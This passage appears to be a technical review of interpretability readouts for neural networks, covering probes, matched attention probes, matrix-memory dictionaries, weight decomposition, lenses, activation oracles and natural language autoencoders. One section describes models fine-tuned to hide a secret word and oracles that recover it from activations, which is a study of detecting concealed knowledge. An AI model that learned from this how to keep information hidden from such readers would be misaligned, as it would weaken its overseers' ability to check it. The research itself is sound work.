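Shared architecture could also explain part of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, randomly initialised models resembled each other more than trained ones did. But for four of their five properties, Lee and Kondor's probes scored close to chance on a network with random weights, so a high similarity score evidently does not guarantee that a probe will transfer.

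A linear probe can carry over between two networks even if their activations have not converged in distances or neighbours, and similar neighbours do not guarantee that it will. If one network's activations are a stretched version of the other's, every linear probe has an exact counterpart, although distances and neighbours may differ. If they are a gently bent version, most neighbours stay the same, but a straight boundary between two classes may become a curve that no linear probe can reproduce.

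### Conditions for a successful transfer

Transferring a probe from network A to network B does not require detailed knowledge of B's architecture. A table of paired activation vectors from the two networks is enough. But each of these transfers began with a probe for A whose form already relied on an assumption about how networks store features. An affine map between the networks does not provide the right form if it is unknown.

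In GRUs that repeat sequences, a wide network gives each position its own subspace, so a linear map can add up its tokens at decreasing scales and produce the onion code that a narrow network uses. The peeling probe from a narrow GRU should therefore work on a wide one after this map. No affine map can turn the onion code into separate subspaces, because a linear probe could then read the onion code, and it recovers only 1% of the sequences. A linear probe carried from a wide GRU to a narrow one would therefore fail, although the narrow network holds nearly all the same information.

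A more powerful map would remove this obstacle, but its success would be uninformative. If B's activations identify the input, as they do for the transformers that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, an unrestricted map could recover the text and compute how A would process it. Any readout for A would then transfer to any such network, even an untrained one. The non-linear alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues have the same problem, and here too a successful transfer is informative only because the map is simple.

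Finally, a carried readout can only detect features that somebody has already found in network A. A's probes will not detect a feature that exists only in B, such as the political directions that Jiralerspong and Bricken found. Researchers have to study B itself to find such a feature.

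## Readouts shaped like a part of the network

A transferred probe can fail because its form is wrong for the second network's code, and a researcher can't tell from the activations alone which form is right. One candidate is a readout that copies the form of the network's next component, since later computation can use only what that component can extract from an activation. This takes level 3 knowledge, so the researcher must know what kind of component comes next but doesn't need its weights.

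### The architectural bottleneck principle

Pimentel and colleagues turn this idea into a rule, the architectural bottleneck principle. Under this rule, a probe used to estimate how much information a component could extract from its inputs should have exactly the component's form. The researcher copies the component's layout, starts from random weights and trains the copy on labelled examples. In terms of $\mathcal V$-information, the family of readouts contains every function the component could compute with some choice of weights.

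For the final layer of a typical network, the rule gives a linear probe, because the network's last component takes weighted sums of the final activation and applies the softmax function, as a linear probe does. The rule doesn't justify linear probes at earlier layers, where an attention head or an MLP takes the activations as input. Lee and Kondor, by contrast, use the symmetry of the final layer to choose one family of probes for every layer.

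The rule also limits a probe's power to that of the network component it copies. The GRU probe with feedback, which could read onion codes when linear probes could not, fits the rule because it copied the network's decoder.

### A probe shaped like an attention head

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to grammar. A dependency tree attaches the main word of a sentence to an artificial root and every other word to the word it depends on. In "dogs bark", "dogs" attaches to "bark", which attaches to the root. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that access several words at once, so a transformer can use such a tree only through them.

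An attention head has two matrices, $K$ and $Q$. From the activations $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two words it computes a score and then a weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i) \cdot (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

The attentional probe has the same form, with new matrices of the same size as the model's own. It multiplies the weights along the edges of a tree and divides by the total for all possible trees:

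$$q(\text{tree}) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{tree}'} \prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}'} w_{ij}}.$$

Suppose "bark" gives weight 0.8 to the root and 0.1 to "dogs", while "dogs" gives 0.7 to "bark" and 0.2 to the root. The correct tree has a product of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The only other tree with a single word attached to the root has 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probe therefore gives the correct tree a probability of 0.56/0.58, or 0.97. For long sentences there are far too many trees to list, but a theorem about graphs gives the total directly. (No attention head performs this last step, so the probe copies how a head computes its weights and adds a way to turn them into a tree.)

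| Model, at its best layer | Bits the probe extracts | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT, layer 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The estimated total, 31.2 bits per English sentence, comes from the best of 50 larger parsers trained on the same kind of activations. A better parser might raise this estimate, which would lower the percentages. Results for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish were similar. The probe extracted much less information from an untrained transformer, so training makes the trees easier for an attention head to extract.

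As a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues set $K = Q$. This imitates the earlier structural probe, which infers a tree from the distances between activations. The raw score between two words is then the same in both directions, so only the root and the normalisation can show that "dogs" depends on "bark" and not the reverse. The best such baseline extracted 23 bits in English, 5 fewer than the attentional probe on BERT. Real heads have separate matrices, so the baseline underestimates what they could do. But the baseline also has half as many weights, so some of the difference may come from size.

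The larger parsers, which do not copy any component of the network, extracted the most, so a matched probe is not the best way to read a tree from activations. It is meant to set an upper bound on what one attention head could read.

### Available syntax and used syntax

The bound could be far above what BERT's heads extract. Pimentel and colleagues tested this by putting the weights from BERT's own heads into the tree formula. None of the heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Earlier, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, had similarly found heads that track a single type of dependency, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

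The information may be spread over many heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes a classifier that reads the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT and attaches 77% of words to the right parent. In *Decoding Probing* (2024), classifiers that each read one head mostly scored below 0.8 on grammatical contrasts, while one that read all 20 heads of a layer scored above 0.9. But a trained classifier that combines many heads may compute something that no part of the network computes.

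*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a readout of attention weights that needs no such training. For each word and each head, the readout picks the other word with the largest attention weight in either direction and checks whether the two are linked in the dependency tree. This measures what a head attends to but still doesn't show whether the model depends on it.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tests that dependence in GPT-2, where four heads link subjects to verbs. Redirecting all four to a competing noun weakened the model's preference for words that fit the true subject but didn't reverse it. Evidence that these heads mattered more than a random baseline was limited and conflicting. The model may also hold the subject elsewhere, or the heads may be left over from earlier in training, when they mattered more.

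*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also found no broad relationship between models' scores on syntax probes and their performance on tests of specific grammatical rules. Scores from a control probe trained on a non-syntactic task correlated strongly with one of the tests. The matched, attentional form of probe has not become standard even for reading syntax, the property it was designed for. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* used structural probes, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) still uses an undirected structural probe.

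### Attention probes as detectors

A simpler attention probe has become common for classifying whole texts. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives its form, which for activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at successive tokens is

$$\text{score} = \sum_s w_s\,(\theta_v \cdot a_s), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot a_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\theta_q \cdot a_{s'}}}.$$

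The vector $\theta_q$ determines which tokens count, and $\theta_v$ determines what the readout takes from them. The readout only loosely resembles a real attention head because its query is fixed, whereas a real head's query depends on the current token.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a large advantage for this form in predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from activations recorded during its reasoning. The attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%, with chance at about 25%. As a control, an identical attention probe was trained on random labels and scored 28%. The paper takes this as evidence that the real probe reads out information and does not compute the answer itself. The control cannot show this, because a probe trained on random labels has no reason to predict real answers, however much it can compute.

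The advantage may also have little to do with copying a component. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that combining activations across a text can recover a signal that no single position retains. Suppose $\theta_v \cdot a_s$ is 1 at one token and 0 at the other 99. The mean is 0.01, which noise could easily hide. If $\theta_q \cdot a_s$ is 10 at the relevant token and 0 elsewhere, the attention probe returns 0.996. But taking the largest of the 100 values returns 1 without copying any part of a transformer.

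*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such probes as transforming the activations at each token and then aggregating across tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe, for example, leaves the activations unchanged, takes a weighted sum at each token and averages the results. Comparing probes that differ only in their aggregation, including several with generic rules, would show whether attention helps because it resembles the network or because it can ignore irrelevant tokens.

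### Dictionaries for matrix memories

The case for matching seems stronger when the object to be read is not a vector. Some recurrent language models keep their memory as a matrix. In the simplest version, which *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention* (2025) describes, each token produces a key vector and a value vector, and the model adds their outer product to the memory. The outer product $k v^{\top}$ contains every coordinate of $k$ multiplied by every coordinate of $v$. For $k = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 0, 1)$, it is

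$$k v^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 6 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $v$, so the matrix has rank 1. A later token reads the memory with a query $q$, which returns $(q \cdot k)\,v$. The query $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 0, 1)$, and the query $(2, -1)$ returns the zero vector because it is perpendicular to the key.

Gated DeltaNet, used in the Qwen3.5 models, also forgets and overwrites:

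$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old memory, the term with $k_t k_t^{\top}$ removes what the memory stored under the same key, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the new write.

A standard sparse autoencoder can treat a 128-by-128 memory as one vector of 16,384 numbers. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes atoms that have the same form as a single write to the memory. Each atom is the outer product of two 128-number vectors, so it takes only 256 numbers. Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms on the memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using a TopK autoencoder with 32 atoms active at a time. At the attention head Young studied most, only 316 of the atoms were ever active on held-out text.

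The restriction reduces the number of parameters but also lowers accuracy somewhat. The table gives Young's reconstruction errors, in units of $10^{-5}$, and the dictionary sizes that follow from the preprint's formulas.

| Dictionary | Parameters | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened atoms | 67 million | 2.61 | 2.58 | 30.1 |
| Outer-product atoms | 34 million | 2.83 | 2.69 | 52.8 |
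| Outer-product atoms and encoder | 1.1 million | 4.07 | 3.09 | 54.0 |

At layers 1 and 9, outer-product atoms reconstruct the memory nearly as well as flattened ones. At layer 17, where a single outer product dominates the memory less, the error is 75% higher.

### Replacing one write with an atom

Reconstruction is a weak test, so Young also tried substituting atoms for the model's own writes. At a position where the autoencoder activates atoms, the test replaces the model's write with the most active atom, at its measured strength, and lets the model continue. It then uses the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how far the final token probabilities move from those of the unmodified model. For comparison, one run deletes the write and another replaces it with a random atom. All of this requires running the model, which is level 4.

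| Memory | Median divergence with the atom | With the write deleted | With a random atom | Positions where the atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Gated DeltaNet layers, the atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. But deletion is a weak baseline, and at layers 1 and 17 the atom reduced the median divergence by less than a third, so the model's predictions were still far from normal. At layer 9, the atom reduced the median divergence by 63%.

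The size of the divergences is also puzzling. Deleting one write at layer 9 moved the predictions by a median of 1.09, yet deleting the writes wherever any of a large class of atoms was active raised the prediction loss on whole passages by only 0.005 bits per token.

An atom also doesn't need to resemble the write it replaces to do better than deletion. Young divided the active atoms into 222 that point in roughly the same direction as the model's writes and 94 that do not. Among the atoms tested, the two groups beat deletion about equally often, at 91.4% and 89.0%. One atom was almost perpendicular to the writes it replaced but still beat deletion at about 93% of positions. When Young scaled this atom up to the size of a real write, it did much worse than deletion, so testing atoms at their natural strength evidently doesn't detect a difference that matters at full strength.

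The outer-product form can be used to calculate an atom's effect on the output. The change in a token's score should be roughly the dot product of one half of the atom with the later query, times the dot product of the other half with the token's output weights, times a factor for forgetting. Young reports that this formula explains 98% of the variance in Gated DeltaNet. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but describes in an appendix fitting the forgetting factor separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. This fitting could account for much of the agreement. When Young used the formula to choose new edits at single positions, it predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time but did not predict its size.

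### Whether the atoms had to match

Several of Young's results suggest that matching the form of a write is not enough. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, which is chance, even though the dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the smaller model's. Plain DeltaNet also writes outer products but lacks the forgetting gate. Its best-aligned atoms had a median cosine similarity of 0.997 with the model's writes, but replacement succeeded at only 48.3% of positions. Young argues that because nothing fades from this memory, the atoms learn the average direction of all past writes rather than the write at a given token.

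The individual atoms are unstable too. When training runs differed only in their random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms from one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The proportions of the two classes of atoms were similar from run to run, but a researcher would have to interpret the individual atoms again for each new dictionary.

Young also tried rank-2 atoms, each the sum of two outer products. Replacing writes with rank-2 atoms raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.82%, compared with 0.76% for rank-1 atoms. In a separate comparison at single positions, the rank-2 atoms did very slightly better. These results are weak evidence either way. A rank-2 atom becomes a rank-1 atom when its second part is zero, so there was little reason to expect rank-2 atoms to do worse.

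The preprint doesn't include the decisive comparison, which would be to run the same test on ordinary flattened atoms. A query can read any matrix of the right size, so the fact that later tokens read the memory with a query doesn't support Young's claim that replacing a write requires an outer product. A flattened atom folded back into a 128-by-128 matrix could also replace a write, although it might combine several writes and so be harder to interpret.

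The appendix does test a flattened dictionary whose output is forced into the matching form. The test rebuilds the whole memory from the dictionary's active atoms, keeps the single outer product closest to the result, rescales it to the size of the real write, and inserts it.

| Memory | Outer-product atom beats deletion | Flattened dictionary, cut to one outer product |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.25% | 91.36% |
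| Mamba-2 | 82.85% | 76.30% |
| RWKV-7 | 45.3% | 47.8% |

In Gated DeltaNet, the model that the method was designed for, the generic dictionary does just as well. Both methods fail in RWKV-7, although Young's conclusion says that atoms beat deletion there as well. Only Mamba-2 shows an advantage for matching. (The 82.85% comes from an earlier and narrower test than the 88.1%, so the latter has no flattened counterpart.)

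Even for Mamba-2, it is unclear which form of atom matches the writes. Young calls the writes diagonal and gives the atoms a diagonal form, but *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention* lists Mamba-2 among the models that add gates to an outer-product memory. By that description, the two models have different gates but the same basic form of write, so the advantage of 6.55 percentage points might come from something other than the match.

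### A confidence readout built from a network's energy

Some architectures provide a readout that needs no training at all. In a predictive coding network, each layer also has weights that predict the activations of the layer below it. The network's energy adds up the errors of these predictions and a penalty at the output:

$$E = \sum_{l} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_l - g_l(z_{l+1}) \rVert^2 + \mathrm{CE}(z_L, y).$$

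Here $z_l$ is the activation of layer $l$, $g_l$ makes the prediction from the layer above, and CE is the cross-entropy between the output $z_L$ and the class $y$. (The squared error is an average over coordinates.)

Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, studied a probe that uses this energy to judge how likely the network is to be right:

1. Fix the output at one of the $K$ possible classes.
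2. Let the lower layers adjust to reduce the energy.
3. Record the final energy, and repeat for every class.
4. Predict the class with the lowest energy, and use the gap to the second lowest as the confidence.

The usual alternative, the softmax margin, is the gap between the two highest output probabilities. The energy depends on every layer, so it seems to contain more information. Cacioli argues that in standard networks of this kind it mostly contains the same information. Once the output is fixed at a class, the cross-entropy term is the same for every class. The lower layers hardly move, and in one trained network the energy fell by only 0.08% as they adjusted. What differs between classes is therefore mainly how well the prediction from each class fits the activation that the input had already produced. If training has aligned the predictions with the activations, this fit follows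 the ordinary output probability $p_k$:

$$E_k \approx -\log p_k + R_k + C.$$

The constant $C$ cancels when the probe compares classes. The residual $R_k$ comes from the other layers, and training does not push it to be larger for wrong answers. If the two most likely classes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, their energies differ by $\log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$ without residuals. Residuals of 0.3 and −0.2 reduce the gap to 0.75, for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

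Cacioli tested the argument on small image classifiers. Each score below is the probability that a correct answer receives more confidence than an incorrect one.

| Network | Energy probe | Softmax margin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 0.766 | 0.871 |
| Trained with noise while the layers adjust | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| The same, with weight updates averaged over several noisy states | 0.754 | 0.831 |
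| Ordinary classifier with added top-down predictions | 0.767 | 0.777 |

The energy probe did worse than the softmax margin every time, even though it needs a separate run for each of ten classes and the margin needs only one ordinary pass. It nearly matched the margin in the ordinary classifier, but in the others the gap was too wide for the two readouts to be equivalent, so the residual makes the energy less useful.

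The evidence is limited to one random seed, networks of about two million parameters and 1,280 test images. Cacioli presents the formula as an approximation, not as a proof that an energy probe can never do better. The formula doesn't apply to predictive coding networks whose layers move substantially as they adjust, because the energy could then reflect computation that the ordinary output does not. The argument also doesn't cover networks with skip connections or attention, including transformers.

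## Readouts that use the network's weights

A researcher who gives a readout the same form as a network component still has to fit the readout's weights to examples. The network's own weights are already trained, and they can provide information that is missing from the activations. For example, the small network that approximates $x^2$ has the same hidden activations as the zigzag network, but its output weights are (1, 2, 2) rather than (1, −2, 2).

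### Dictionaries trained on what a layer does

An ordinary sparse autoencoder penalises all errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the network's output. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs a hidden activation in each of these two small networks with an error of (2, −1, 0). The squared error is 5 in both, but the squaring network's output stays the same, because 2 − 2 = 0, while the zigzag network's output changes by 4.

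An end-to-end sparse autoencoder takes this difference into account. It has the usual encoder and decoder, but training runs the network twice on each input, once normally and once with the reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of the activation $h$. If $f(h)$ is the output that the later layers compute from $h$, training minimises

$$D\big(f(h),\, f(\hat h)\big) + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where $D$ measures how much the two outputs differ. Atoms along directions that later layers ignore no longer lower the loss, so the dictionary has no reason to include them. The weakness of this objective is that very different reconstructions can lead to the same output. The later layers may then reach the right answer by a route they don't normally take, unless training also penalises changes in their activations.

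Transcoders, which Barez and colleagues recommend for MLPs, are trained on a single layer's computation. The encoder turns the MLP's input $x$ into sparse strengths $z$, and the decoder uses them to predict the MLP's output:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d z + b_d) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

Each transcoder atom reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, an atom can also write to the outputs of several later layers. Training a transcoder takes only recorded pairs of inputs and outputs, so level 2 is enough, whereas training an end-to-end autoencoder needs level 4.

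Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that transcoders replace a layer with simpler functions of a different form. This makes it hard to relate an atom to the layer's weights, to edit those weights with predictable results, or to say what the layer will do on unfamiliar data. They instead decompose the weights themselves.

### Splitting the weights into components

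Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced this approach at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into components of the same length. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers. Training repeats three steps:

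1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects each output.
2. Add up only the components with the largest estimates, and run the resulting network on the same inputs.
3. Adjust the components so that this reduced network gives the original outputs, while all the components together still add up to the original weights and each keeps a low rank.

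The three features at 120 degrees show what a good split looks like. A network that stores them in two dimensions has their directions as the columns of its weight matrix, which is the sum of three pieces:

$$W = w_1 e_1^{\top} + w_2 e_2^{\top} + w_3 e_3^{\top}.$$

Here $e_i$ selects the $i$th input. If only feature two is active, at strength 2, the second piece alone produces the activation (−1, 1.732), so removing the other two pieces doesn't change the activation. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, gives at most two pieces because this matrix has rank 2.

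Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. On the network that stores five features as a pentagon, the components matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 but were only 89% as long. On a network that stores 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 94% as long. The pentagon result required an adjustment to the method that didn't help elsewhere, and training on such a small network was brittle.

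Sparse autoencoders can sometimes find directions like these from activations alone, so a second test is more informative about what the weights add. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to approximate $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs, so every neuron had to contribute to several functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. The output barely changed when they removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, whereas the error rose sharply when the removed half included those components. Some components also partly computed a second function.

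They then spread the 50 neurons over two layers. Many of the components now spanned both layers, as the true functions did, although more of them combined two functions than before. Single-layer dictionaries would split each function into two parts, and the researcher would have to work out which parts belong together.

### From toy networks to a small language model

APD does not scale well, because every component is as large as the whole network. Ten thousand components for a network with 67 million weights would require storing 670 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the storage needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which researchers can later group into full components. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, each piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the method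 to transformers.

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team work at the company Goodfire, developed a stricter version and applied it to a whole language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces $u_c v_c^{\top}$ plus a small remainder.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each piece is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1.
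3. Multiply each piece by a factor between $g$ and 1, and run the model. Some of the factors are random, and others come from a search for the values that do the most damage.
4. Adjust the pieces and their importance so that the output stays the same, while as few pieces as possible are important at any token.

The method can shrink a piece with importance 0 by any amount but must keep a piece with importance 1 whole. It tries many combinations because two pieces can hide each other's effects. If one piece raises a token's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

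The model's 24 decomposed matrices became 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever important. An average token needed 205. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. The last column shows what share of the original training run's total computation had been used when the model had the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
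|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training, even though 2.94 is close to 2.71. The pieces marked as important therefore miss much of what the model learned later. Searching for damaging factors is a harder test than random shrinking. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces evidently matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every combination.

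They also compared their method with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active elements, counted in three ways, their pieces raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did. This comparison favoured their method because its pieces were trained on the model's output, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. When they matched the objectives, their method no longer had a consistent advantage, although the transcoders overfitted more to whichever objective they were trained on.

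The pieces are useful for attention, where information may be spread over many heads, because one piece of an attention matrix can span several heads. This removes the need for a trained classifier to combine them. Bushnaq and colleagues found such pieces that work together to attend to the previous token. They also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

Each piece $u v^{\top}$ contains a linear readout. When an activation $h$ enters the matrix, the piece computes $v \cdot h$ and writes the result along $u$. The direction $v$ acts like the weights of a linear probe, but finding it requires no labeled examples. (The atoms in Young's WriteSAE are also rank-one, but they describe what a network writes to its memory rather than the network's weights.) Bushnaq and colleagues note that $v \cdot h$ can be large even when the piece has no importance, for instance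 because later weights suppress its effect. Comparing $v \cdot h$ with the piece's importance therefore separates information the piece picks up from information that affects the output, to the extent that the importance estimates are right.

Braun and colleagues call their framework architecture-agnostic because any network has weights to split. That describes the mathematics reasonably well, but the experiments so far cover small MLPs and transformers, the largest of which is far smaller than the models researchers have studied with sparse autoencoders.

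### Reading activations with the network's own output layer

A writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the output layer directly to activations from earlier layers. It needs no training, but it assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which was not true of Mamba's early layers.

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, replaces this assumption with measurements of how an activation affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes how Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used it in July 2026 to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which give the change in each output for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. In the two small networks, the derivatives of the output with respect to the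 hidden activation are (1, 2, 2) and (1, −2, 2), so the lens would differ even though the activations are the same.

Computing these derivatives requires the weights, and estimating them by trial requires the ability to change activations during a run. Building the lens therefore requires level 4. Since the lens uses averages over many contexts, someone could in principle build it once and then apply it to stored activations.

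### Language models that answer questions about activations

A lens returns single tokens. In 2024, Patchscopes and a similar method, SelfIE, made longer answers possible by inserting an activation into a prompt and letting the model continue the text. LatentQA, from the same year, fine-tuned the model to answer questions about inserted activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on more varied data and tested them on tasks unlike their training. An oracle works in four steps:

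1. Run the model under study on a text and record its activations, for example from the middle layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder.
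4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step rescales the recorded activation to the length of the oracle's vector:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Rescaling lets one oracle handle activations of very different lengths, but it discards those lengths. In the three-feature example, feature two gives the activation (−1, 1.732) at strength 2 and (−2, 3.464) at strength 4. These are identical after rescaling, so an oracle that receives only the rescaled activation cannot determine the feature's strength.

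The training data consisted of about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the tokens before or after an activation. One of the four main evaluation tasks used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while the models responded to prompts that didn't contain the word, then asked an oracle to name the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

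The word's absence from the prompt matters because an activation may identify the whole prompt, as it does for the transformers that Nikolaou and colleagues studied. An oracle can then reconstruct the text and answer as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a confound that makes oracles hard to evaluate. Using a secret that exists only in the weights rules out the simplest version of this confound. Another test of this kind used facts about fictional people that models had learned in fine-tuning. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

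Oracles are also unreliable in ways that probes are not. Their answers sound confident even when they are guesses, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

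### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with an autoencoder that encodes activations as ordinary text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

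Both copies first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. After this initial training, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and after full training they explain 60% to 80%. Some of this accuracy may come from descriptions that restate the input. The second copy has the same early layers as the model, so a description that resembles the original text should produce a similar activation.

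The descriptions can contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false details usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more often true. They therefore check important findings by other means.

One check used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in a description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering worked only about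 half the time.

### Whether the reader must match the network

Oracles and natural language autoencoders both start from copies of the model they read, but a reader can also be built from a different model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B to read activations from models in the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model did.

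A trained adapter connects the two models by turning each activation into a series of vectors that Qwen can accept as if they were tokens. The researchers first train only the adapter, so that Qwen can reproduce the text that produced an activation. They then tune both the adapter and Qwen on questions about the text. For another model, they can keep the tuned Qwen and train only a new adapter.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The score measures how similar in meaning the answers are to reference answers, and higher is better.

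| Reader of Llama's activations | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama, with an adapter | 0.379 |
| Llama, as a LatentQA reader | 0.370 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned for Llama | 0.369 |
| Llama, as an activation oracle | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned for another model, with a new adapter | 0.346 |
| Llama without training (Patchscopes) | −0.147 |

A different model can read Llama's activations almost as well as Llama itself can. Training the adapter on stored activations also works, so the researcher needs Llama's activations and the texts that produced them, but not Llama's weights. This requires level 2 knowledge of the network under study, since each adapter works for one layer.

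The first stage of training teaches the adapter to recover text, which introduces the same confound that complicates the evaluation of oracles. The test questions concern the content of short passages, so a reader could answer them from a reconstructed passage. Qwen did much worse at retrieving facts when the researchers removed the adapter's output, which shows that the activations do supply the information. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* presents its answers as readouts, not as explanations of what causes the network's behaviour.

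All of these models are transformers, though they differ in size, developer and training data. None of the experiments has a language model read the state of a recurrent network such as Mamba. The adapter accepts any vector, so this could in principle be tried, but the adapter would have to learn from examples how the network encodes information. With small GRUs, an ordinary MLP can fail to learn this even when the information is present.

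### Searching for the input

Someone who can run the network can recover information from an activation without learning a code at all. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, start from a target activation $h$ and search for the input that comes closest to producing it:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x\ L\big(f(x),\, h\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network up to the layer in question and $L$ measures the mismatch. The search starts with a guess, runs the network on it, uses gradients to adjust the guess, and repeats. For text, it adjusts a score for every possible token at each position. The method works for any network that gradients can pass through, and the experiments covered both convolutional networks and transformers.

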